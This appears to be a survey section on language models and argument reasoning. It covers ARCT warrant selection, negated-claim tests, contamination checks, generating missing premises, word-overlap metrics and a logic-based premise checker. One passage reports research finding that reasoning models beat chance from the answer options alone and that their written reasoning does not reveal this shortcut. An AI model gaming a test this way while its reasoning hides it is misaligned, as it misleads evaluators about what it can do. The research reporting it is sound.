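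When the claim is negated, the alternative becomes the right answer, so its two-point advantage now helps the model. If the new claim is also one point more probable after its proper warrant, the model gets this item right by three points. The model therefore gets one item of the pair right and one wrong, even though each claim was slightly more probable after its proper warrant.

The joining words can also affect the result. In one item that Zhou and colleagues print, the claim is the same in both sentences, but the sentence with one warrant uses "and since" and the other uses "but since". If they did this in every item, the sentences the model compared differed in more than their warrants.

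### Scores close to guessing

Half of the negated-claim test set consists of the original items, so a model's score on the negated copies alone can be calculated from its scores on the original items and on the full set. The last column of the table gives this score for five of the nine models.

| Model | Original items | Whole negated-claim set | Negated copies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 54.3% | 59.9% | 65.5% |
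| XLNet-large | 56.3% | 57.0% | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 50.0% | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| BERT-large | 47.7% | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| GPT2-medium | 46.2% | 52.7% | 59.2% |

All nine models did better on the negated copies than on the originals, whereas models fine-tuned on the original items do worse on the negated copies. A preference for natural wording would explain this. The correct warrants are edited copies of the alternatives, so they are probably a little clumsier on average, and in the negated copies the alternative is the right answer. The n-gram model showed no such preference on the test set, but it was a much cruder measure of how natural the wording is.

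RoBERTa-large's 59.9% is too high to be luck alone. The model got about 88 more pairs entirely right than entirely wrong, so the claim must have helped it choose. Perhaps it had learned something about how search engines relate to monopolies, or perhaps it merely rated a negative claim as more natural after a negative warrant. For GPT2-medium the difference is about 24 pairs, which could be chance.

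After fine-tuning, RoBERTa averaged 81.5% on the same set. Either it learned a lot from fine-tuning, or scoring whole sentences misses much of what a model can do. The worked example suggests that the scoring method accounts for part of the difference.

The same models did far better on simpler material. RoBERTa-large chose the more sensible statement in 79.2% of pairs such as working 8 hours a day and working 25. Zhou and colleagues suspected that ARCT was harder because it takes more steps of inference. Two annotators counted the steps in 100 items from each test, and scores tended to fall as the count rose. But the annotators counted only the logical connections written in the sentence, and the difficult steps in ARCT are the unwritten ones. For example, they counted three steps in an argument that comment sections have failed because they distract the writer from work, leaving out the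 unstated idea that distracting people is a failing.

They give a human score of 90.9% for both versions of the test. Habernal and colleagues reported the same figure for participants with extensive training in reasoning, who answered only the original items. It is therefore a demanding standard for those items, but it doesn't measure how well people do on the negated copies.

### Slightly altered pairs

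Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model changes its answer when a small edit changes which answer is correct. One of their pairs begins with a choice between "people usually like wealth" and "people hardly like wealth". Replacing "like" with "hate" in both makes the second sentence correct instead of the first.

They made 75 such pairs by each of four methods: adding words, deleting words, swapping two words and replacing words. The items came in roughly equal numbers from ARCT and two other tests. A model counted as consistent on a pair if it got both versions right or both wrong, so random guessing would be consistent on 50% of pairs.

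| Model | Adding | Deleting | Swapping | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 29% | 33% | 55% | 44% |
| XLNet-large | 36% | 39% | 36% | 23% |
| BERT-large | 26% | 26% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT2-medium | 24% | 24% | 51% | 24% |

Most of these scores are well below 50% because the models often kept their answers after the edit had made them wrong. The researchers concluded that the models' common sense was superficial. That seems right for these models, but the test included about 25 ARCT items per method and had no separate ARCT score, so it provides little evidence about warrants in particular.

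### Training a model on valid syllogisms

Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020), in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, used a measure that corrects for natural wording. It starts from perplexity, which is *e* raised to minus the average log probability per word. Low perplexity means that the model finds a text predictable. Write PP(c) for the perplexity of a completion c on its own, and PP(c | p) for its perplexity after a prompt p. The relative perplexity is

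relPP(c, p) = PP(c | p) / PP(c)

A value below 1 means that the prompt makes the completion more predictable, and the lowest value decides the answer.

Suppose the prompt is the reason with one of the warrants, and the completion is the claim about Google. With the invented numbers from before, the six-word claim has a perplexity of 10.3 after the correct warrant and 12.2 after the alternative. If the claim's log probability without a prompt is −18, its perplexity without one is 20.1, and the relative perplexities are 0.51 and 0.61. The correct warrant now has the lower score, because the score no longer includes the probability of the warrant's own words.

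Betz and colleagues tested whether practice in deduction would improve GPT-2's reasoning in general, as critical thinking courses assume it does for students. They wrote 71 valid argument patterns and used them to generate thousands of short arguments about relatives, football fans, and the ingredients of shampoo and soap. In one argument, every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James, and no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore. The model has to finish the conclusion by writing that Brad's workmates are *not* classmates of Theodore.

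They mixed these arguments with an equal number of extracts from news stories and old books and trained three sizes of GPT-2 on the mixture. The figures below show how often the models completed the conclusion correctly, including any "not".

| Training | Familiar subjects | New subjects and phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other patterns only | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Trained on the pattern tested | 99.9% | 76.2% |

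Without the training, GPT-2 scored 10.7%. The impressive result is the gain on patterns missing from the training data, but these models also wrote the exact opposite of the right conclusion in 17% to 22% of cases.

The researchers then tested an argument unlike anything in the training data, with the premises that every philosopher is mortal and that Hermes is not mortal. After training on only three basic patterns, the largest model concluded in all 100 attempts that Hermes is not a philosopher. Before training, it had reached that conclusion only twice, and had more often repeated or contradicted a premise. The smallest model also succeeded only twice after the same training, and sometimes wrote about unrelated subjects such as football or shampoo.

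Some of the skill carried over to other tests. Accuracy rose by 5 to 17 points on a diagnostic set of sentence pairs similar to NLI items. On SNLI, the smaller models gained up to 8 points, while the largest got worse. Accuracy on ARCT did not improve.

### Deductive form and background knowledge

The conclusion about Hermes follows from the arrangement of the words. It would still follow if we replaced "philosopher" with a made-up noun and "mortal" with any adjective. A model can therefore learn the pattern without learning anything about philosophers or death.

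No such pattern picks out the right warrant in the Google item. Neither warrant makes the argument deductively valid as it stands. You could make the argument with the right warrant valid by adding the premise "if people can choose not to use Google and other search engines don't redirect to it, Google is not a harmful monopoly". But adding the same conditional with the alternative warrant in it would make the other version valid too. To tell which conditional is believable, you have to know what redirecting does to a person's choices, and practice with syllogisms doesn't teach that.

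The lack of improvement on ARCT fits this account but isn't strong evidence for it. GPT-2 scored near chance on ARCT in Zhou's test as well. If it lacked the necessary knowledge, better logic would not have raised its score, even if the task needs both knowledge and logic. The trained models also struggled most with unfamiliar patterns that involved negation. ARCT's warrants often differ by a negation, so part of the models' difficulty may have been with the form of the arguments.

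In *Towards LogiGLUE*, Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, on ten collections of reasoning problems, many of them computer-generated deductions. The resulting model scored 77.2% on the negated-claim test set, compared with 72.3% for the same model fine-tuned on ARCT alone. So training on other reasoning problems can help with warrants. But the ten collections also included about 170,000 items in which the task is to find a plausible explanation for everyday events, such as tired campers staying up for a few hours on a cold night. These items are at least as likely as the deductions to have produced the gain.

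### Chat models

Once chat models could follow instructions, researchers no longer needed to compare probabilities. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) gave several models the original ARCT test items as ordinary questions. Their prompt contains the debate's title and description, the reason, the claim and both warrants. It also includes the statement that "the warrant explains why the claim follows from the reason" and an instruction to output only "Warrant 1" or "Warrant 2".

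They used three versions of this prompt: one with no worked examples, one with four random examples from ARCT's training set, and one with an instruction to think step by step before answering.

| Model | No examples | Four examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.850 | 0.876 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-22B | 0.652 | 0.779 | 0.753 |

These scores are macro F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for the answers "Warrant 1" and "Warrant 2", rather than accuracies. When the two answers are about equally common, macro F1 is usually close to accuracy, but it is lower for a model that favours one answer. A model that always answered "Warrant 1" would be right about half the time but score only 0.33.

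These results are much better than GPT-2's, even allowing for the different measure. With no examples, Llama and Qwen scored higher than the best run of fine-tuned BERT and the winner of the 2018 competition, which Habernal and colleagues put at 71.2%. They also scored higher than the average human participant, who got 79.8%. With four examples, Llama matched the people who had extensive training in reasoning. The gap between Llama and Qwen is too small to mean much on 444 items.

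The low step-by-step scores probably have little to do with reasoning. Ajjour and colleagues allowed only 300 tokens (words or fragments of words) for the reasoning and answer combined, and assigned a random answer whenever their program couldn't find one. Across their five argument-reasoning tasks, Qwen reached the limit before finishing in 78% of cases. The share must have been lower on ARCT, since random answers to 78% of the items would have kept Qwen's score below about 0.61. If its finished answers were as accurate as its answers with four examples, it failed to finish a little over half of the ARCT items. Llama often didn't follow the required format, which could also have led the program to replace correct answers with random ones. A rerun with a generous token limit would be easy to do and would settle the matter.

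GPT-4.1 took the same tests, but its ARCT score is not reported separately. With no examples, it averaged 0.556 across the five reasoning tasks, slightly ahead of Llama's 0.524.

There appears to be no published ARCT score for any model released in 2026, or for any prompted chat model on the negated-claim test set. In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested GPT-4 on other parts of their collection, but they used the ARCT items only with their fine-tuned models.

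The missing scores on negated claims matter more than the missing models, because a model can do well on the original items without using the claim, as BERT did from the warrants alone. A chat model has far more world knowledge than BERT did, so if the correct warrant is usually the truer one, it could score highly by choosing the more believable warrant.

Recent models do use the options in this way on other tests. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports that models still beat random guessing when they see the answer options without the question. Letting them reason for much longer did not significantly raise these options-only scores. The written reasoning did not reveal the shortcut either. GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked but found no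 obvious sign of whether the pick was correct.

Running the ArgBench prompt on the negated copies, and again with the reason and claim removed, would take an afternoon. If Llama's answers depend on the arguments, its score on the copies should stay fairly high, with some loss on items where the negated argument makes little sense. If it is picking the more believable warrant, its average over originals and copies should fall towards 50%.

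### Have the models seen the answers?

Habernal and colleagues keep the ARCT data in a public GitHub repository, and the items have been available since 2018. Companies train language models on large amounts of web text, so a recent model's training data may well include the test items and their answers. This overlap, called contamination, would defeat the purpose of a zero-shot test.

Some models are trained on ARCT deliberately. In *ArgInstruct*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and colleagues (2025) turned 105 tasks from research on argument into written instructions and used most of them, including choosing ARCT's warrants, to train a version of Google's Gemma 2. They kept existing divisions between training and test items where there were any, so the test answers should not have been in the training data. But the model was trained on items with the same cues that misled BERT, and its score on ARCT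 would not be zero-shot. The ArgBench collection has now put the ARCT items online again, formatted as prompts.

If Llama could only guess at the items it didn't remember, it would have to remember the answers to about 73% of them all to reach 86.5%. If it could solve 80% of the rest by reasoning, remembering a third of the answers would be enough. Memorising 73% seems unlikely, given that Mistral scored only 65.2% when the same data had been public for years. Memorising a third is quite possible, and it would be enough to lift a model from the level of an average participant to well above it.

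The most direct check is to search the training text for the test items, as Branco and colleagues did for RoBERTa. This is rarely an option now, because the makers of most large models don't release that text. Without it, a researcher can still try several things:

- Give the model a reason and the first half of a warrant, and see whether it continues word for word. ARCT's warrants are often oddly phrased, so an exact match would be hard to put down to chance. A failure proves little, since a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the item.
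- Swap the order of the two warrants. A model that remembers "Warrant 1" as the answer will now be wrong.
- Reword the items without changing the arguments. A large drop points to memory of the wording, although a model with a fragile grasp of the argument might also stumble.
- Negate the claim. A model that remembers which warrant went with a reason will choose it again, and this time it will be wrong. But the negated copies have been public since 2019, so a model could have memorised those too.

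New items, written after a model's training ended, would be better than any of these. ARCT's 1,970 items cost about $6,000 to build, or roughly $3 each, so a few hundred more should be affordable even at higher wages. Human participants could also answer the new items and their negated copies, which would give the negated-claim test its first human score.

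## Asking models to write the missing premise

Asking a model to write the warrant is a useful check on the high ARCT scores of recent chat models, because the model can't pick the more believable of two options. But models can write many different sentences, and someone has to decide which are acceptable. ARCT avoided this problem by offering only two answers.

W. W. Norton's textbook section *2.5 Implicit Premises* gives two rules for supplying a missing premise. The premise should narrow the gap between the stated premise and the conclusion, and it shouldn't commit us to more than is necessary. In the umbrella argument, "it is wet outside" breaks the first rule because it adds almost nothing to "it is raining". "Everyone should take an umbrella whenever it rains" breaks the second. "It is bad to get wet" does reasonably well on both, but satisfying one rule makes it harder to satisfy the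 other, so two careful people can easily settle on different premises.

### How people fill the gap

Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, measured how much people differ in the premises they write. They gave three annotators 500 pairs of claims about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Each pair joined a commenter's claim to a broader claim that earlier annotators had matched with it. The annotators wrote the premises needed to get from the first claim to the second, without further guidance.

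One annotator wrote 3.6 premises per gap on average, another 2.6 and the third 2.0. The third also rejected 14.5% of the pairs as not matching at all, compared with 1.2% for the first. On average, the annotators' answers had only 32% of their words in common.

In one pair, the commenter predicts six hours of joy followed by paranoia that would cause a third world war, and the broader claim is that legalising marijuana causes crime. The first annotator linked the two with six premises, including that paranoia causes war, that war causes aggression and that aggression is a crime. The third wrote only that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. The shorter answer is better because it works without the strange step from war to crime. But both annotators saw paranoia as the link, so they disagreed less than their wording suggests.

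The material probably added to the variation, because the annotators were connecting each comment to a claim someone else had chosen for it. Boltužić and Šnajder accept that the commenter might have chosen a different claim and different premises.

*Enriching Argumentative Texts with Implicit Knowledge* (Becker, Staniek and colleagues, 2017) got more agreement by having annotators revise one another's work. Five native speakers with a background in linguistics worked on 464 pairs of connected sentences from short German texts. Two wrote down the missing information in as few and as simple sentences as possible, then corrected each other's versions. Two others separately merged the corrected versions, and the fifth produced the final text. Word overlap between the two versions rose from 10% in the first drafts to 36% after the corrections and 57% after the merging.

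Much of this rise came from the procedure, because both mergers started from the same two drafts. The first drafts better show what people write independently, and they shared very little wording even though both writers had been told to be brief. The fifth annotator accepted both merged versions as equivalent in 68% of cases. Habernal and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the experts as converging on a single proposition. One pair accepted as equivalent was that older people have more experience and that people of retirement age are considered more experienced, either of which could serve as the missing premise.

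The annotators did agree on the kind of sentence to add. About 81% of the clauses they added were general statements about a class of things, compared with 48% of the clauses in the original texts. This fits Hitchcock's view of a warrant as a general rule.

### A template for missing premises

Singh, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *IRAC*, restricted the form of the answer instead. Their annotators filled in a chain of causes:

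action → causes or suppresses → missing link → causes or suppresses → outcome

The action comes from the claim and the outcome from the reason. For example, if the claim is that we should ban surrogacy and the reason is that it often creates abusive and coercive conditions for women, the completed chain is that banning surrogacy causes a decrease in the number of women working as surrogates, which suppresses abusive and coercive conditions for women. The annotator adds only the middle part and the two causal verbs, and shortens the reason into an outcome.

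For each of 952 arguments on six topics, up to five Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a chain. Other workers then checked whether the chain was logical, whether the middle part added a real link rather than a paraphrase of the reason, and whether the outcome kept the reason's meaning. Most of a chain's judges had to pass it on all three checks. This left 2,636 of the 3,569 chains, covering 909 arguments. The work cost about $3,500, excluding pilot runs.

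Two experts then judged whether the chains in a sample of 50 approved ones were correct. Their agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure much like kappa. This figure does not measure whether different workers wrote the same chain, which they almost never did, since 2,617 of the 2,636 chains are unique. The experts were stricter than the workers. One rejected 12 of the 50 chains and the other 16.

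The template makes answers easier to compare, but it covers only the factual premise. As in the dog-fighting case, the argument also needs a warrant. A completed template explains how a ban would reduce abuse, but not why reducing abuse justifies a ban when regulation might do the same with less harm to willing surrogates.

### Learning to write warrants from stories

ARCT has too few items to train a text generator from scratch. *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan, 2021) therefore uses about 50,000 training examples from a different task. Each example gives the beginning and end of a very short story and a plausible explanation of how one led to the other. In one, Amy looks through her mother's old scrapbooks and realises that her mother once dated her history professor. The explanation is that Amy found pictures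 of them together.

Their method had four steps:

1. A commonsense model called PARA-COMET, a relative of the COMET model described earlier, guessed the intention behind the first sentence. For Amy, the guess was "to find something".
2. The researchers joined the beginning, the guess and the ending into one input.
3. They fine-tuned BART, a language model that turns one text into another, to write out the whole story with the explanation in the middle. The explanation always began with "And since".
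4. To complete an argument, they replaced the beginning with the reason and the ending with the claim. BART wrote out the whole argument, and they kept the middle sentence as the missing premise.

The analogy is a bit loose. Finding the pictures is another event in Amy's story, whereas a warrant is usually a general reason for drawing a conclusion. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that people often reason in everyday arguments by finding a plausible explanation, and they cite the story in which Sherlock Holmes infers from a dog's silence that it knew a midnight visitor. But the missing premise there is a rule rather than an event, namely that dogs generally bark at strangers.

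They tested the method on 50 arguments from each of three collections: ARCT, the 2016 data from Boltužić and Šnajder, and *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019), which annotates the same short texts Becker and colleagues used. Three Mechanical Turk workers voted on whether each premise was plausible, and the majority decided. The last column gives BLEU-1, an automatic score for word overlap with a human-written premise.

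| Source of arguments | Plausible, stories only | Plausible, with guessed intentions | BLEU-1, with guessed intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 50% | 58% | 10.6 |
| Boltužić and Šnajder | 48% | 66% | 44.1 |
| *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* | 38% | 56% | 15.6 |

Over all 150 arguments, the guessed intentions raised the number of plausible premises from 68 to 90. The gain on ARCT alone was four arguments, which could be luck, but the overall gain is more convincing.

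These premises may be plausible without being warrants. For the argument that vaccination should be mandatory for all children because vaccinations save lives, the full system generated "Vaccinations are the best way to prevent childhood diseases." This is relevant, and a judge could fairly call it plausible, but it mainly strengthens the reason. Someone who accepts it can still object to compulsion, and a premise about when the state may override parents would answer that objection much better.

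Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned BART on their causal chains. Workers judged 56% of 100 chains correct when the model was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, and 72% when it was trained and tested on the same topic. It may have scored higher on a familiar topic because it had learned more about it, or because it reused stock phrases. On capital punishment, it wrote mostly repetitive links under both setups. Singh and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the chains for one argument together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the model could have been trained on other people's chains for the same arguments it was tested on.

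### Why word overlap misleads

BLEU-1 starts with the share of words in an answer that also appear in the reference, the premise a person wrote. If the answer has *c* words, of which *m* appear in the reference, and the reference has *r* words, then

BLEU-1 = (m / c) × penalty

The penalty is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter.

The table shows scores for three answers to the Google item: ARCT's alternative warrant and two invented answers. The reference is ARCT's correct warrant, "other search engines do not redirect to Google".

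| Answer | Words shared | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| All other search engines redirect to Google | 6 of 7 | 0.74 |
| People can choose other search engines | 3 of 6 | 0.36 |
| A company whose customers can leave has little power to harm them | 1 of 12 | 0.08 |

The third answer is a good warrant but gets the lowest score. The second more or less repeats the reason. The alternative warrant gets the highest score, even though it is the wrong answer. The same would happen with most ARCT items, because their two warrants are worded similarly.

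The scores from Chakrabarty's experiment have a similar problem. BART without fine-tuning scored 28.2 on the 2016 arguments, although Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that it could not write plausible premises. The full system scored only 10.6 on ARCT, even though people found 58% of its premises there plausible. Perhaps the premises in the 2016 data reuse more words from the claims they connect, in which case a model could score well by repeating its input.

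BERTScore is meant to be less literal. It uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text. "Firm" can therefore get credit for matching "company". But it compares an answer with only one reference, so it can't identify a good warrant based on a different idea. A missing "not" may also lower the score very little.

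Ajjour and colleagues scored ArgBench's ten writing tasks with BERTScore. Four of these tasks ask for a missing premise, using data from ARCT, Boltužić and Šnajder, the short German texts and the story collection. The eleven models' averages across the ten tasks ranged from 0.789 to 0.865. Without worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B both scored 0.836, although the larger model did much better on the reasoning tasks (0.524 to 0.387). The two models might write equally well, but it seems more likely that BERTScore doesn't reflect a difference in quality, since raw scores tend to be high even for unrelated sentences. Ajjour and colleagues acknowledge that automatic scores are unreliable for generated text. They had people rate a sample of counterarguments, but no warrants.

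*Mind the Gap* (2023) shows another difficulty with reference answers. It deleted sentences from students' essays, told models where the gaps were, and scored them on how closely they restored the missing text. This method produces thousands of examples with known answers with little effort. However, those answers are sentences that students thought worth writing down, and people mostly leave warrants unstated.

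### What judges add and miss

A human judge can accept an answer that matches no reference. In one ARCT item, the reason is that deaf students need more specialised education, and the claim is that states need special schools for the deaf. The reference premise is that parents can't always enrol deaf students in a private school. Chakrabarty's system wrote that deaf students "are not being served well in the schools", which links the reason to the claim at least as well.

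A single question about plausibility covers too much. Chakrabarty's workers had to give one yes or no on whether a premise was grammatical, relevant, in line with common sense and sufficient to complete the argument. Their agreement was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, so they often judged the same premise differently. People also fill gaps in arguments without noticing, so a judge who already sees why vaccines might be compulsory may accept a premise that doesn't complete the argument. The separate checks used for IRAC are better, particularly the one that rejects a paraphrase of the reason, but the experts' stricter verdicts suggest that the workers still accepted many premises they should have rejected.

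A language model could apply the same checks to thousands of answers at little cost. But it might miss the same errors as the writer, particularly if the same model writes and judges the answers, and it could reward a true and well-phrased sentence that the argument doesn't need. To test either kind of judge, researchers could reuse a step from the making of ARCT, showing the judge the claim and the written warrant and asking which of two reasons fits them. They could also include some alternative warrants among the answers and count how many the judge accepts.

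### Premises written by recent models

Recent language models can write a fluent missing premise from instructions alone. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave DeepSeek v3.2 a reason and a claim and asked for one, two or three statements leading from the reason to the claim. Each statement had to be under ten words, and the prompt told the model to avoid pronouns and not to repeat the claim. Feng and Hunter then passed the statements to a logic solver.

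The last instruction addresses a weakness. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, the same model wrote chains of six steps, and the researchers always discarded the sixth because it so often repeated the claim. The claim does follow from a premise that repeats it, but such a premise makes the reason unnecessary, so it can't be the warrant.

In one example, the argument is that landfills are bad for handling our trash because they produce a lot of odour. Asked for a single premise, the model wrote, "Odor is a negative environmental impact." This is a decent warrant because it is general, makes the smell count against landfills, and is only slightly stronger than the argument needs.

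The six-step version is worse:

1. Odour indicates poor decomposition of the waste.
2. Decomposition releases harmful gases.
3. The gases pollute the surrounding air.
4. Air pollution harms human health.
5. Health hazards show that waste management is inadequate.
6. Inadequate management makes landfills a bad solution.

The model's chain commits someone who complained about a smell to a theory about gases and disease. Its first step is doubtful, because waste can smell when it is decomposing normally. Each statement sounds reasonable next to the ones before and after it, as in the human-written chain from paranoia through war to crime, and the last is close to the original claim. Judged by the textbook's second rule, the model did better when it could write only one sentence.

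The researchers report no human ratings of these premises, so it's unclear how typical the good one is. *Project EXPLAINER*, a Université Côte d'Azur research project on enthymemes, says current systems often miss essential assumptions or invent unfounded ones. The long landfill chain fits this description, but the project offers the description as motivation and gives no error rates to support it.

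Many arguments also need more than one premise. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), the reconstructed arguments have an average of 8.15 premises, about 41% of them implicit. Arguments written by language models have a smaller share of implicit premises than those written by people, so a test built from machine-written arguments would probably make models look better at writing missing premises than they are.

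In real discussions, someone first has to notice that a premise is missing. Sviridova, Cabrio and Villata (2026), in *Is There Anything More Deceptive than an Obvious Fact?*, still call detecting and reconstructing implicit parts "overly challenging". They annotated 78 full discussions from Change My View, a forum where people invite others to argue with them, and sorted what was left unsaid into implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating), presupposition (what a statement takes for granted) and ambiguity. Their experiments test whether models can find and classify these cases, but not how well models write the missing premise.

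### Asking a question instead

A system can also show that it has found an assumption by questioning it. The 2025 Workshop on Argument Mining included a shared task on critical questions, which test whether an argument holds up. Systems wrote three questions about each debate passage. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. It counted as unhelpful if it was sensible but unlikely to challenge anything, and as invalid if, for example, it could be asked about any text or brought in ideas that the passage didn't contain. The winning team, ELLIS Alicante, used one small language model to write many questions and another to select the best.

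Asking questions about an argument avoids some of the trouble with written warrants, because a questioner doesn't have to decide exactly what the arguer believed, and three different questions can all be useful. The ban on all-purpose questions also matters. Without it, a model that always asked "What is the evidence for this?" would do quite well without reading the passage.

A useful question needn't concern the warrant, though. Someone could challenge the landfill argument's warrant by asking whether a bad smell is enough to make landfills a poor way of handling waste, or challenge its stated reason by asking whether modern landfills really smell that much. Both questions would be useful under the rules of the task, so to measure how well a system finds warrants, the judges would also have to record which part of the argument each question challenges.

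## Checking missing premises with formal logic

Formal logic can be used to check a written premise without asking people to judge its plausibility. If the reason and the new premise together entail the claim, a program can find a proof. If they don't, the argument is still incomplete. But such programs work on formulas, so the sentences must be translated first, and the translation can go wrong in many ways.

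In March 2026, Feng and Hunter tried this with the short chains of premises that DeepSeek v3.2 had written. For each helpful chain, DeepSeek also wrote an unhelpful one that led from the reason to a neutral or contradictory statement instead of the claim. Several much smaller programs then translated and checked the chains, so a failed proof may reflect their weaknesses rather than DeepSeek's.

### From sentences to a proof

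The first of these programs is a parser, which turns each sentence into a graph of its meaning. The nodes are concepts, and the labelled links show who does what to what. The notation, called Abstract Meaning Representation, leaves out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, so similar sentences tend to get the same graph.

A second program rewrites the graph as a formula. "The boy does not want to go" becomes

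arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy))

Here arg0 marks whoever does something, arg1 marks what they do it to, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Read literally, the formula means that the boy wants something other than to go, but the sentence doesn't imply that he wants anything. Small errors like this can determine whether a proof exists.

Feng and Hunter illustrate the remaining steps with the premise "A tiger is walking in the cage" and the claim "A tiger is moving".

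1. The premise becomes two atoms (the smallest parts of a formula), arg0(walk, tiger) and location(walk, cage). The claim becomes one, arg0(move, tiger).
2. Templates turn the atoms back into short phrases, such as "tiger walk" and "tiger move".
3. An embedding model represents each phrase as a list of numbers. For two lists u and v, the program computes the similarity u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction. "Tiger walk" and "tiger move" score 0.8483.
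4. The score is above the threshold of 0.6, so the program treats the two atoms as the same statement and gives both the letter x₁. The atom about the cage becomes x₂.
5. An NLI model checks for contradictions. There is none here.
6. The premise is now x₁ ∧ x₂ and the claim is x₁. A SAT solver, which searches for a way to make a formula true, looks for a case where the premise is true and the claim false. That would require x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₁, which is impossible, so the claim follows.

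The logic in step 6 is trivial. The real inference, from walking to moving, happens in step 4, and it depends on a similarity score that is the same in both directions. So if the premise were that a tiger is moving, the program would also prove that it is walking, although it might be rolling over.

If the claim is instead that the tiger is *sleeping* in the cage, the NLI model rates the two pairs of atoms as contradictory, with scores of 85 and 82 out of 100. With a cut-off of 80, the program correctly finds a contradiction. But Feng and Hunter's main test used a cut-off of 90, which neither score reaches. Since the program checks for contradictions only between atoms it has already matched as similar, at that cut-off it would probably wrongly conclude that the walking tiger is asleep.

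Warrants pose a particular problem for this translation. Feng and Hunter introduce their method with the umbrella argument, writing r for a forecast of rain and u for taking an umbrella. The premise r doesn't entail u, but r and r → u (if r, then u) together do. Their translator builds formulas only from "and" and "not". These can express a conditional as ¬(r ∧ ¬u), but the parser marks a "not" only where it finds a negation in the sentence. A general rule such as "odour is a negative environmental impact" therefore becomes another fact rather than a conditional. The program usually proves a claim by matching each of its atoms to one in the reason or the added statements, and never applies the warrant as a rule.

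### What the program proved

Feng and Hunter tested the program on ARCT and on very short stories like the one about Amy and the scrapbooks. Each story comes with two explanations of how its beginning led to its ending, and the task is to choose the more plausible one. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction. In one item, Jane, a professor who teaches piano, spends the morning sipping coffee and reading a book. The better explanation is that none of her students had a lesson that day, and the worse one is that two of them came early.

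Feng and Hunter treated the beginning as the reason, the ending as the claim, and the better explanation as the missing premise. The table shows how often the program found a proof. Each cell covers 250 items.

| Added premise | ARCT | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Written by a person | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One generated statement | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Two generated statements | 49.6% | 66.0% |
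| Three generated statements | 56.0% | 71.6% |

On ARCT, the human-written warrants raised the number of proofs from 69 to 73. One statement from DeepSeek raised it to 120, and three raised it to 140.

Many of these proofs must be mistaken, so they don't establish that DeepSeek writes better warrants than people do. The ending of a story almost never follows logically from its beginning, yet in the first row the program "proved" 124 of the 250 endings with nothing added. Jane's morning doesn't follow from the better explanation either, because she could have spent her free time gardening. An explanation only has to make the ending unsurprising, so a strict checker would have found few proofs in any row of the stories column, except where DeepSeek had written the ending into its own statements.

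The table also has no penalty for false proofs. The correct answer for every item is that the claim follows, so a program that always gave this answer would score 100%.

Feng and Hunter ran a second test with an equal number of unhelpful premises, where the right answer is that the claim does not follow. They report F1 separately for the two answers. A program that never found a proof would score 0.67 on "does not follow", and theirs scored exactly this with the original premises of both collections. With generated statements, it scored between 0.70 and 0.75, so it distinguished helpful chains from unhelpful ones to some extent. On "follows", its best score for ARCT was 0.58, below the 0.67 that a program would get by always answering "follows". Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because Feng and Hunter picked the best thresholds for each score on the same items.

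### Better warrants or more of the claim's words?

The prompt gave DeepSeek the claim and instructions to write steps "starting from the premises and finishing with the claim", without repeating the claim. A chain written this way will tend to end with something close to the claim, which a phrase-matching program needs.

The ARCT warrants had no such advantage. They are small edits of the alternative warrants, and they often share few words with the claim. For example, the warrant "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" doesn't mention monopoly or harm, so the program can match almost nothing in it with the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly.

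The gain from longer chains is also unsurprising. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion, and each extra statement adds atoms that might match the claim. The program can occasionally lose a proof when a new atom displaces an earlier match, but longer chains should generally produce more proofs, regardless of the quality of the added statements.

The unhelpful chains don't settle the question, because DeepSeek wrote them to end in something other than the claim. A better control would run the program on the generated statements without the reason. If it still proved most of the claims, the statements would be asserting the claims rather than connecting them to the reasons. Researchers could also have DeepSeek write its statements without seeing the claim. We can't be sure without those tests, but better warrants seem unlikely to explain why adding a single generated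 statement produced 51 more proofs when adding the human-written warrants produced only four.

Feng and Hunter say that their experiment measures only the effect of adding more steps within their own system, and that it tests fixed premises rather than unrestricted generation. They did not compare the program with other classifiers or try other wordings of the templates, and different wordings could change the similarity scores. The method also depends on how well the parser works and on whether the templates cover the material.

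### Why a good warrant leaves a gap

The program's loose matching only partly explains why human-written warrants helped so little. A perfect checker would probably have proved even fewer of the claims.

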